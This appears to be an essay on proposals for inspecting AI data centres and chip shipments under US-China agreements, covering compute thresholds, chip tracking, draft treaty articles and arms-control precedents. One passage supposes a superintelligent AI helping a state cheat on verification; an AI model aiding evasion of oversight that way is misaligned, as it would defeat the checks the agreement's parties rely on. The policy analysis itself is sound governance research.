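# Inspection of AI data centres and chip shipments by rival states or neutral third parties

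## What would be inspected, by whom and under what agreement

Inspection of AI data centres and chip shipments is a proposed way to check whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house the processors companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Under most proposals, inspectors would enter these buildings, count the processors and examine records of their use. Some proposals would also trace new processors from the factory to the data centre. The inspectors might come from a rival state, an international body or a team combining the two.

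*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for wanting inspections. A state that limits its own AI while others secretly don't puts itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse any limit unless it can confirm that others are keeping to it. As of December 2026, no known agreement gives one state's inspectors access to another state's AI data centres. There are only proposals, precedents from other fields, and statements from governments and companies about what they might accept.

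### What a data centre contains, and why proposals count chips

The most important component is the AI chip, a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. Each server holds several chips, and racks hold the servers. Cables and switches connect the racks into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster from the data centre, the facility that houses it and may host several clusters. The facility also needs cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about a kilowatt per chip, and names cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

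Governments worry about what AI models can do, but inspectors would count hardware rather than the models themselves, which are software. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that computation has and that data, algorithms and finished models lack. Outsiders can detect it because large training runs need physical plant and a great deal of power, states can withhold it through export controls and licences, and anyone can quantify it. Baker and colleagues also choose hardware, after ruling out electricity, which has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space for an inspector to find. Hardware is also easier to track because few companies make it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes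 the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

A training run that obeys a limit on computation may still produce the model the limit was meant to prevent, because better training methods get more capability from the same computation. Models can also gain abilities without new training by computing longer when they answer. Daley (2026) raises both points in *Proving the Negative* and defends training computation only as a near-term indicator. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely, and they think verification should cover the most advanced systems long enough for defences to catch up.

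### Measuring a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the run uses 40% of that capacity. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. The size of the run is then

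100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ansari explains that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This cluster would pass that threshold on its third day and 10^26 FLOP on its twenty-ninth.

An inspector visiting a data centre can establish two of the four factors in the calculation of training compute. The inspector can count the chips against a list of serial numbers, and the chip model determines their top speed. A visit does not show how heavily the chips were used or for how long. A hall looks the same after 25 days of training, which would stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations, as it does after 90 days, which would reach three times that threshold. To establish usage and duration, inspectors need records or measurements made while the machines run.

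A rule could avoid the difficulty by limiting a cluster's computing speed instead of its total computation. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 took this approach in part by requiring reports on clusters with fast internal networks and speeds above 10^20 operations per second. A later order revoked it in January 2025. The example cluster is exactly at that threshold. Inspectors could check a speed limit with little more than a chip count, but the limit would also cover clusters that only serve customers and train nothing.

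Smaller clusters can reach the same total if they run for longer. With 10,000 chips, the example run would take 900 days, which few developers would accept in a race. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. At the speeds assumed above, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

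### An agreement to test the idea on

Proposed agreements differ greatly in what they would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Under their plan, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, every chip would sit in a monitored facility, and operators would switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

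Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a weaker agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation and allow it to be monitored. Both could go on building more capable models, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under their own national law. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit under rules that let the host hide whatever is irrelevant to compliance. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

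Daley does not claim that the two governments want this. The bargain makes sense only if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expected to win outright soon would have no reason to warn anyone. The case also leaves out the other countries that host chips and rent out computing, whose cooperation a real agreement would need. It is still useful because it shows who must reveal what to whom. Daley gives no figure for the threshold. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the operator of the example cluster would have to declare the 90-day run before starting it, and an inspector who first heard of the run in its fifth week would arrive after the breach.

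### Four points at which to check a chip

Inspectors could check a chip at the factory, in transit, on installation and in operation.

Inspections at chip factories would aim to establish how many chips exist. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, and could check sample chips from the line for any features an agreement requires. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its data centre. They judge this technically sufficient today because so few plants exist, but they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. One such objection to an agreement between Washington and Beijing is that TSMC is a Taiwanese company.

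Once chips are shipped, a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each chip has been and who has held it, would let inspectors match what left the factory with what arrived. A cruder test, proposed by Wasil and colleagues, is to check customs records for a surge of imports into a region far beyond what its declared data centres need. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that diversion in transit gets easier the fewer chips a violator needs.

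When chips are installed, inspectors compare their identifiers with the operator's declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. This check is the most similar to older arms control because it involves counting objects in a place. It is also the main way to cover chips that left the factory before any agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 20.2 million advanced AI chips already exist, and the record for these would have to start with their owners' declarations.

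When a chip is in operation, inspectors would check what it is computing. They might read activity logs, measure power use, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. They might also fit a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for the link between the data centre and the outside world. The inspecting side stores a timed fingerprint of all traffic in and out, and the operator must later show, on request, that the declared jobs correspond to that traffic. An undeclared job should leave traffic that the operator cannot account for.

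Baker and colleagues' classification of possible violations shows why one checkpoint is not enough. An operator might describe a run falsely, or describe it honestly and hope that nobody notices it breaks a rule. It might also carry out an undeclared run on a cluster that inspectors know about, or own a cluster that they don't. Checks on clusters in operation can help detect all of these except the hidden cluster, for which the record of chips from factory to installation matters most. A sensible violator would choose the route where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance on that route.

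Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

### Who the inspectors would be

Rival inspectors come from the other party to the agreement, as when American and Soviet officials checked each other's nuclear forces. This lets the government that most fears a violation get the results from its own people, but the host has to admit employees of the state from which it most wants to keep secrets.

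A neutral inspector works for an international body or for a state outside the dispute. The example writers on AI cite most often is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The host has less to fear from a neutral inspector than from a rival's, but the other party must rely on findings that it did not make and may not be able to examine.

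In a mixed arrangement, rival and neutral staff might visit together, or the rivals might jointly govern a body whose technicians do the visiting. Daley's secretariat is one such arrangement, although Daley does not say whose nationals would enter an American or a Chinese data centre. Much of the technical literature also leaves this choice open. Baker and colleagues examine verification methods and expressly leave aside which organisations should carry them out. That is reasonable for engineers, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will care who employs them.

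Inspectors of any kind could visit at intervals, stay permanently, or come when a party to the agreement requests a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues describe all three arrangements. An agreement could combine them, with permanent staff at the largest clusters and challenge inspections elsewhere.

### Audits and export checks

Governments already examine AI companies and exported technology, but not under agreements between rivals. In a domestic safety audit, a government or its auditor checks a company under that country's own law. California's Senate Bill 53, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, relies on AI companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The law gives Chinese officials no right of entry and little reason to believe the results. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)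 observes that rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting, which does not replace external oversight. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported computation in the European, American or British approach.

An end-use check is a visit by the exporting state's officials to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared. Only the seller's side inspects, and the seller can make the check a condition of the sale. Under Daley's agreement, each state would both host and carry out inspections, and inspectors would have to establish how large a computation was as well as where the goods were.

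### What exists in December 2026

US-Chinese talks on AI have not got as far as inspection. After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A planned channel for reporting serious AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

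The tools are at very different stages. Baker and colleagues find that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, but that violators could probably get round chip monitoring, whether built into the chips or placed outside them, until research advances substantially. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, gives a more hopeful estimate that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two estimates do not quite conflict, because monitoring equipment that fits around existing chips would spare states the wait for new ones, although Baker and colleagues warn that this equipment also has unsolved problems. *US-China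 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, also calls for further research and testing before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept.

A treaty to pause training could begin without the missing tools. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, expects that such a treaty, if signed now, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Daley's agreement would need those tools because it lets training continue. Its inspectors would have to measure what working chips are doing, and the equipment for that is the least ready.

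## The case that rivals can be brought to accept inspectors

The most detailed argument that rivals would admit inspectors comes from people who want to halt the most advanced AI training altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres. The case for thinking governments could accept this has four premises:

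- The United States and China can both come to fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear inspection.
- The computing that matters sits in a small number of large, conspicuous buildings.
- People on site can do the work of monitoring devices that nobody has finished building.
- Rivals have let each other's inspectors in before.

The draft by Scher and colleagues turns the kinds of visit that Wasil and colleagues had described in 2024 into obligations. It sets quantities, deadlines and a rule for cases in which inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing.

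### Fear of AI against fear of inspectors

Scher and colleagues don't think either government is ready to sign. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to stop developing AI. Their argument depends on leaders coming to share their view that superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, would endanger the state that built it along with everyone else. A leader who put the chance of extinction at even 10% would gain little by winning the race, and would want proof that nobody else was still running it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and industry would lose money, but they judge the race to be worse.

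The argument that fear of AI could lead rivals to accept inspectors draws on a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey is weak evidence of what heads of government believe, and the argument requires the fear to prevail in both capitals at the same time.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give reasons why rivals may not accept inspectors. The benefits of a more capable AI go mainly to its developer, while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone, so a government that thinks those risks fairly low may prefer to race, even if it would have done better under a deal. They also concede that Washington might not need a deal, at least for a while, if export controls and good security preserved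 its lead. And they expect that in some of the futures where states would want verification, model weights and code will be among a government's most closely held secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. This last point seems to me the strongest objection, because whatever makes a government afraid of its rival's AI also gives it more reason to hide its own.

One reply is to bring inspectors in late. Scher and colleagues sketch what they call a hypothetical sequence, beginning with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and limited declarations of chips. The two governments would then exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, including the location and size of their data centres, and would give notice of major training runs. They would test ways of monitoring chips while negotiating limits, and full inspection would start only after that.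 Each step requires a little more than the one before, so a government could stop early having given up little.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led paper, adds that states' willingness to agree depends partly on what they can check. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals politicians could consider, and eventually made possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Better verification helps when a government wants a deal but fears being cheated, though it won't persuade one that would rather beat its rivals than reach a deal with them.

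### Computing that is hard to hide

Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. They think a site with 100,000 of these is hard to hide because of its size and power supply, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

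These figures describe where chips are when nobody has a reason to hide them. Scher and Thiergart expect a violator to spread a forbidden run over many small sites, and improvements in distributed training would make that easier. Better algorithms also shrink the cluster a violator needs. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 chips could do what 27,000 do now.

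The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. It bans work that would make general-purpose training much more efficient or let developers train across scattered, unmonitored sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the two countries would place auditors inside selected organisations. Restricting research is consistent with restricting hardware, but it makes the first premise harder to satisfy, because a government that had agreed to let rival inspectors count its chips would also have to let them question its scientists.

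### What the draft treaty would require

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states could join later. A technical body under the council would receive declarations and coordinate inspections.

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. The main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and by the drafters' figures 100,000 H100s would reach it in just under three hours. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of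 2026 would achieve about what 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, so the margin below DeepSeek-V3 would already be gone. The technical body could lower the limit, subject to a veto by either Council member.

Before a supervised run, the host state would give the technical body access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. They could not take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read, so this may be the hardest clause in the draft to accept for a company whose advantage lies in its training methods.

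Article V would require each state, within 120 days, to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. The state would register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely.

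The 16-chip limit follows from the thresholds. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster below the limit could therefore complete a small training run but would find a banned one impractical. The deadline looks less well supported than the limit, because Scher and colleagues expect in their own appendix that states will register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

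Consolidation also makes data centres easier to attack, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. Article XII allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that breaks the agreement, and they argue that this prospect would deter violations. But the register would also give rivals a list of targets, which could worry a state's military. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. However, the two countries could already destroy each other, so sharing the coordinates probably added little risk.

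Article VI applies the same approach to factories. Monitors would track new chips from fabrication to installation, and production would stop at any plant where they could not do this.

Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. The technical body could combine resident inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If the body judged these methods insufficient, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

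Much of the case depends on this power-off rule. It lets a treaty begin before the monitoring devices are ready, because any doubt counts against the operator. Scher and colleagues compare it with American meat inspection, in which producers cannot slaughter animals unless staff of the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service are on site. They also mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. These examples show that private businesses can operate with permanent inspectors and with a rule that work stops in their absence. But a Chinese inspector in an American data centre, unlike a meat inspector, would work for a foreign government and could well learn something useful to its army.

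Article X provides for challenge inspections. Any party could request one based on credible information, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspection team.

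However, the Council must agree by consensus, and its only members at the start would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would then have to rely on its own verification effort, which would draw on its intelligence services and on everything the technical body learns. The draft forbids the technical body to filter or withhold information from the two governments. That lets each side judge the evidence for itself, but it also removes much of the protection a host would normally expect from neutral inspectors.

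### People in place of devices

Scher and Thiergart argue most directly for human inspectors. Many of the best technical tools don't exist yet, but physical access can often replace them. For example, chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away, but inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras now. They could also detect a forbidden training run with existing technology, by reading the code a cluster is running.

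They rated the feasibility of dozens of measures. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times given cover both designing and introducing a measure.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
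| Interviews with AI staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Switching off a data centre | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Portal monitoring of data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by signal response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors and enclosures fitted to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

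Limiting data flow between groups of chips could prevent large training runs while keeping useful services running. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a group of about 128 can answer users' text requests while exchanging little data with other chips. Inspectors could fit slow connections between such groups and use cameras to check that nobody replaced them, all without seeing any code. The method may rule out services that handle images or video, and advances in distributed training could defeat it.

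Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings and call the assumptions behind them very optimistic. For all the ratings, they assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table therefore cannot support the first premise, because the ratings depend on that premise being true. The table shows what determined governments could do once they had decided to admit inspectors.

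The substitution also works least well at military and intelligence sites, where secrecy matters most. Scher and colleagues would let these sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners, though they accept that other parties might find this unfair. A bigger problem is that human inspectors were supposed to stand in for automated monitoring because that technology is immature. If the automated checks at a military site fell short, the power-off rule would require its owners to shut it down, and it is hard to imagine a defence ministry agreeing to that in advance.

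*Verification for International AI Governance*, by an Oxford-led team, assumes that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even that work. It also assumes that developers will be able to train AI across scattered sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. Under these assumptions, it estimates that states could verify compliance with data-centre rules within a few years. One scheme would need single-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had examined and trusted to process secret records without revealing them.

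The main difference between the two approaches is that inspectors could start soon if governments let them read code, while the Oxford scheme protects the code but takes years to build. Aaron Scher is an author of all three works, so their agreement should not count as three independent findings.

### How far the precedents reach

Scher and colleagues support almost every article with an older agreement. Their best example of rivals inspecting each other is the INF Treaty, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the plants, but could not enter the vehicles or the plants. Scher and colleagues concede that the same checks around a data centre would give only some clues about its work, so they want people and cameras inside, which goes further than the INF Treaty did.

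The International Atomic Energy Agency places equipment inside nuclear facilities, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But it is an international body, so its record is little evidence of whether a state would admit inspectors from its main rival. Scher and colleagues claim only that these cases show similar mechanisms are politically and practically possible, and that the argument that this treaty would work has to rest on other grounds. That claim is fair, but when a proposed inspection goes further than the precedent it is modelled on, even its possibility is in doubt.

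### The proponents' conditions

Besides political will, the proponents' plan needs nearly every country with relevant computing power to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months, and that if China paused too, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to do so. They expect the two countries to use their influence to bring in most other states, offering access to chips as a reward and imposing sanctions where necessary.

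Scher and Thiergart want governments to start work before a crisis on the tools that take longer to develop, and to build AI data centres away from military bases so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. They doubt that any of their methods would work if a superintelligent AI were helping one side to cheat.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. The draft treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. Once models could do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to find out what people were using them for at every site that could run them. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard this would be, and that it might become impossible.

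## The case that foreign inspectors will be refused, and what its holders propose instead

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let American and Chinese officials read each other's training code. The main argument that governments will refuse such access comes from political science. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access that lets a rival confirm a state's compliance also reveals that state's weaknesses. Even a state that intends to comply therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out, and its rival may mistake the refusal for a sign of cheating.

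### The least access that reassures and the most that is safe

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. A state with nothing to hide could open enough of its territory to settle any doubt, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Openness must therefore have some drawback besides expense, which Coe and Vaynman identify using a model of two states.

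In the model, one state can arm and the other watches it. (Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both can arm.) In each period the first state decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ, which rises with access. A state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal, worth up to S, while a successful one gains G compared with being punished. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

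[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. It includes λ because a successful attempt becomes known at once and also ends the deal. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to cheat costs 1, success brings 40 and the deal is worth 10. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the other state needs at least a 63% chance. Inspection therefore has to be closer when cheating is quicker and more likely to succeed. This matters for AI because a developer who already has the chips can finish a large training run in about three months.

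The model also sets a ceiling on access. Inspectors may learn where to aim, whom to recruit or which forces are weaker than they look, and all of this improves their government's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that government would gain more by using the knowledge than by keeping the deal. The host foresees this and refuses to open any further. A deal with inspectors therefore exists only if

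least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe for the host.

The two sides can do without inspectors if a state can learn enough from its own satellites and spies. If it can't, and the host keeps other secrets near what is being inspected, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides.

In the model, the only obstacle to a deal is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. If inspection revealed compliance and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the inspection would never have to be perfect.

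Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

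Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack. Governments did limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and reporters could watch.

These records show officials worrying about the trade-off in their own words, which is better evidence than the absence of treaties. They show less about how often that worry decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much the trade-off affected them.

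### Missile silos, biological laboratories and data centres

How much inspectors learn depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and by how widely industry and the armed forces use them. The inspecting state needs more access when the two uses look alike, but the host can safely give less when the technology is widely used, because inspectors of one item may learn about many others.

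| Technology | Military use easy to tell from civilian? | In wide use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Nuclear plants | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspection |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that each state checked by its own intelligence |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban with serious verification problems |

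Missiles were once a hard case. A proposed US-Soviet freeze failed in 1964. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and it refused a US request to inspect both. By the early 1970s, many missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

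Coe and Vaynman credit this change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit it to the growing difference between the two kinds of rocket, which a 1971 American intelligence estimate described. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so this is a shift in emphasis within one line of research. The shift matters for AI because a suspicious state can improve its satellites on its own but can't make its rival build military and civilian facilities that look different.

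Biological laboratories are much harder to inspect. Daley notes that the same fermenter could serve a brewery, a vaccine maker or a weapons programme, and that the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unconnected with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. Daley blames this only partly on the technology, since talks on such a system also failed over export controls, biodefence and commercial confidentiality. But the dispute over confidentiality was also about what inspectors might see.

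Like a missile silo, an AI data centre is a large, fixed installation, and it draws a great deal of power. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley writes that inspectors checking the size of one training run might also learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

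Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic, and expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable difficulties. They argue that the signs of military use lie deep in a system's code, and that governments will not reveal code that could expose other weapons or products. If they are right, the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which proponents of inspection often cite, is less encouraging for AI inspection than it looks. States accepted IAEA inspectors in part because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

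However, the forecast for AI goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles for weapons, and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the omitted technologies would also be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and that no agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them.

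Their forecast also concerns military applications of AI, whereas a compute threshold would cover every large training run, so inspectors would need to know how much computation a run used but not what the model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar years. Governments could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The economic cost would have been enormous. A compute threshold that only the largest runs exceed would cost much less, although the cost would grow if governments lowered the threshold as algorithms improved.

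A broad rule does not protect the other secrets in the building. Operators could keep military and commercial work on separate clusters and open only the commercial ones, but a government that wanted to cheat would then use the military ones. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar gap in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors had wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor military bases. They defend the compromise because demanding complete access might have prevented a deal.

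### A leader's incentives and the value of small disclosures

Daley concedes in War on the Rocks that his own proposal has a limit, because a state that expects a lasting lead has no reason to warn its rival of large training runs. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a permanent AI monopoly may offer no such basis.

This obstacle differs from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, where both states prefer some deal to an arms race and the state that gives up arming receives concessions in return. If a leader expected to win permanent dominance with little sacrifice, its rival would have to offer concessions worth nearly as much, and such concessions are hard to imagine.

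Public statements suggest that both governments think a lead in AI is worth winning. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Neither statement shows that a government expects to keep its lead. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused American industry in perhaps six months, the United States has little reason to expect that today. It might become more confident if AI began to speed up AI research, since much more progress could then happen in six months.

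Daley's second argument is that narrow reports can reveal more than intended. A series of certificates confirming only that each training run complied with the rules may show how often a laboratory experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite pictures, electricity use, hiring and publications to estimate when a new model will be ready. The host also has to consider what a rival with better AI could infer from the same records in five or ten years.

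In the model, such advances reduce the most access a state can safely allow. They may also reduce the access an inspecting state needs, because better analysis of satellite pictures and power use makes undeclared data centres easier to find without a visit. A rival can already get much of the information in Daley's example, so the harm should be measured by what the compliance records would add. Nobody has estimated either effect for AI data centres, and the argument shows that there is a danger but not that it outweighs the benefit.

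Daley proposes a partial remedy called "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the host verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is conjecture whether this could work against a determined state.

### Replies

A government that proposes the strictest inspections might also accept weaker ones. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1980, the Americans wanted inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials then concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same freedom in American plants.

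In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military strength. Coe and Vaynman treat the resulting INF Treaty as support for their theory, because the two sides reached a deal once both thought inspection was less dangerous. The case also shows that whether a state refuses an inspection can depend on how negotiators design it and who judges the risk.

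Other writers think politics is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) finds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad, although technology has also set limits. It advises preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The IPG-Journal commentary *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") argues that New START, the last US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms, worked although each side opened only part of its arsenal. By analogy, states could submit only their riskiest AI models for testing.

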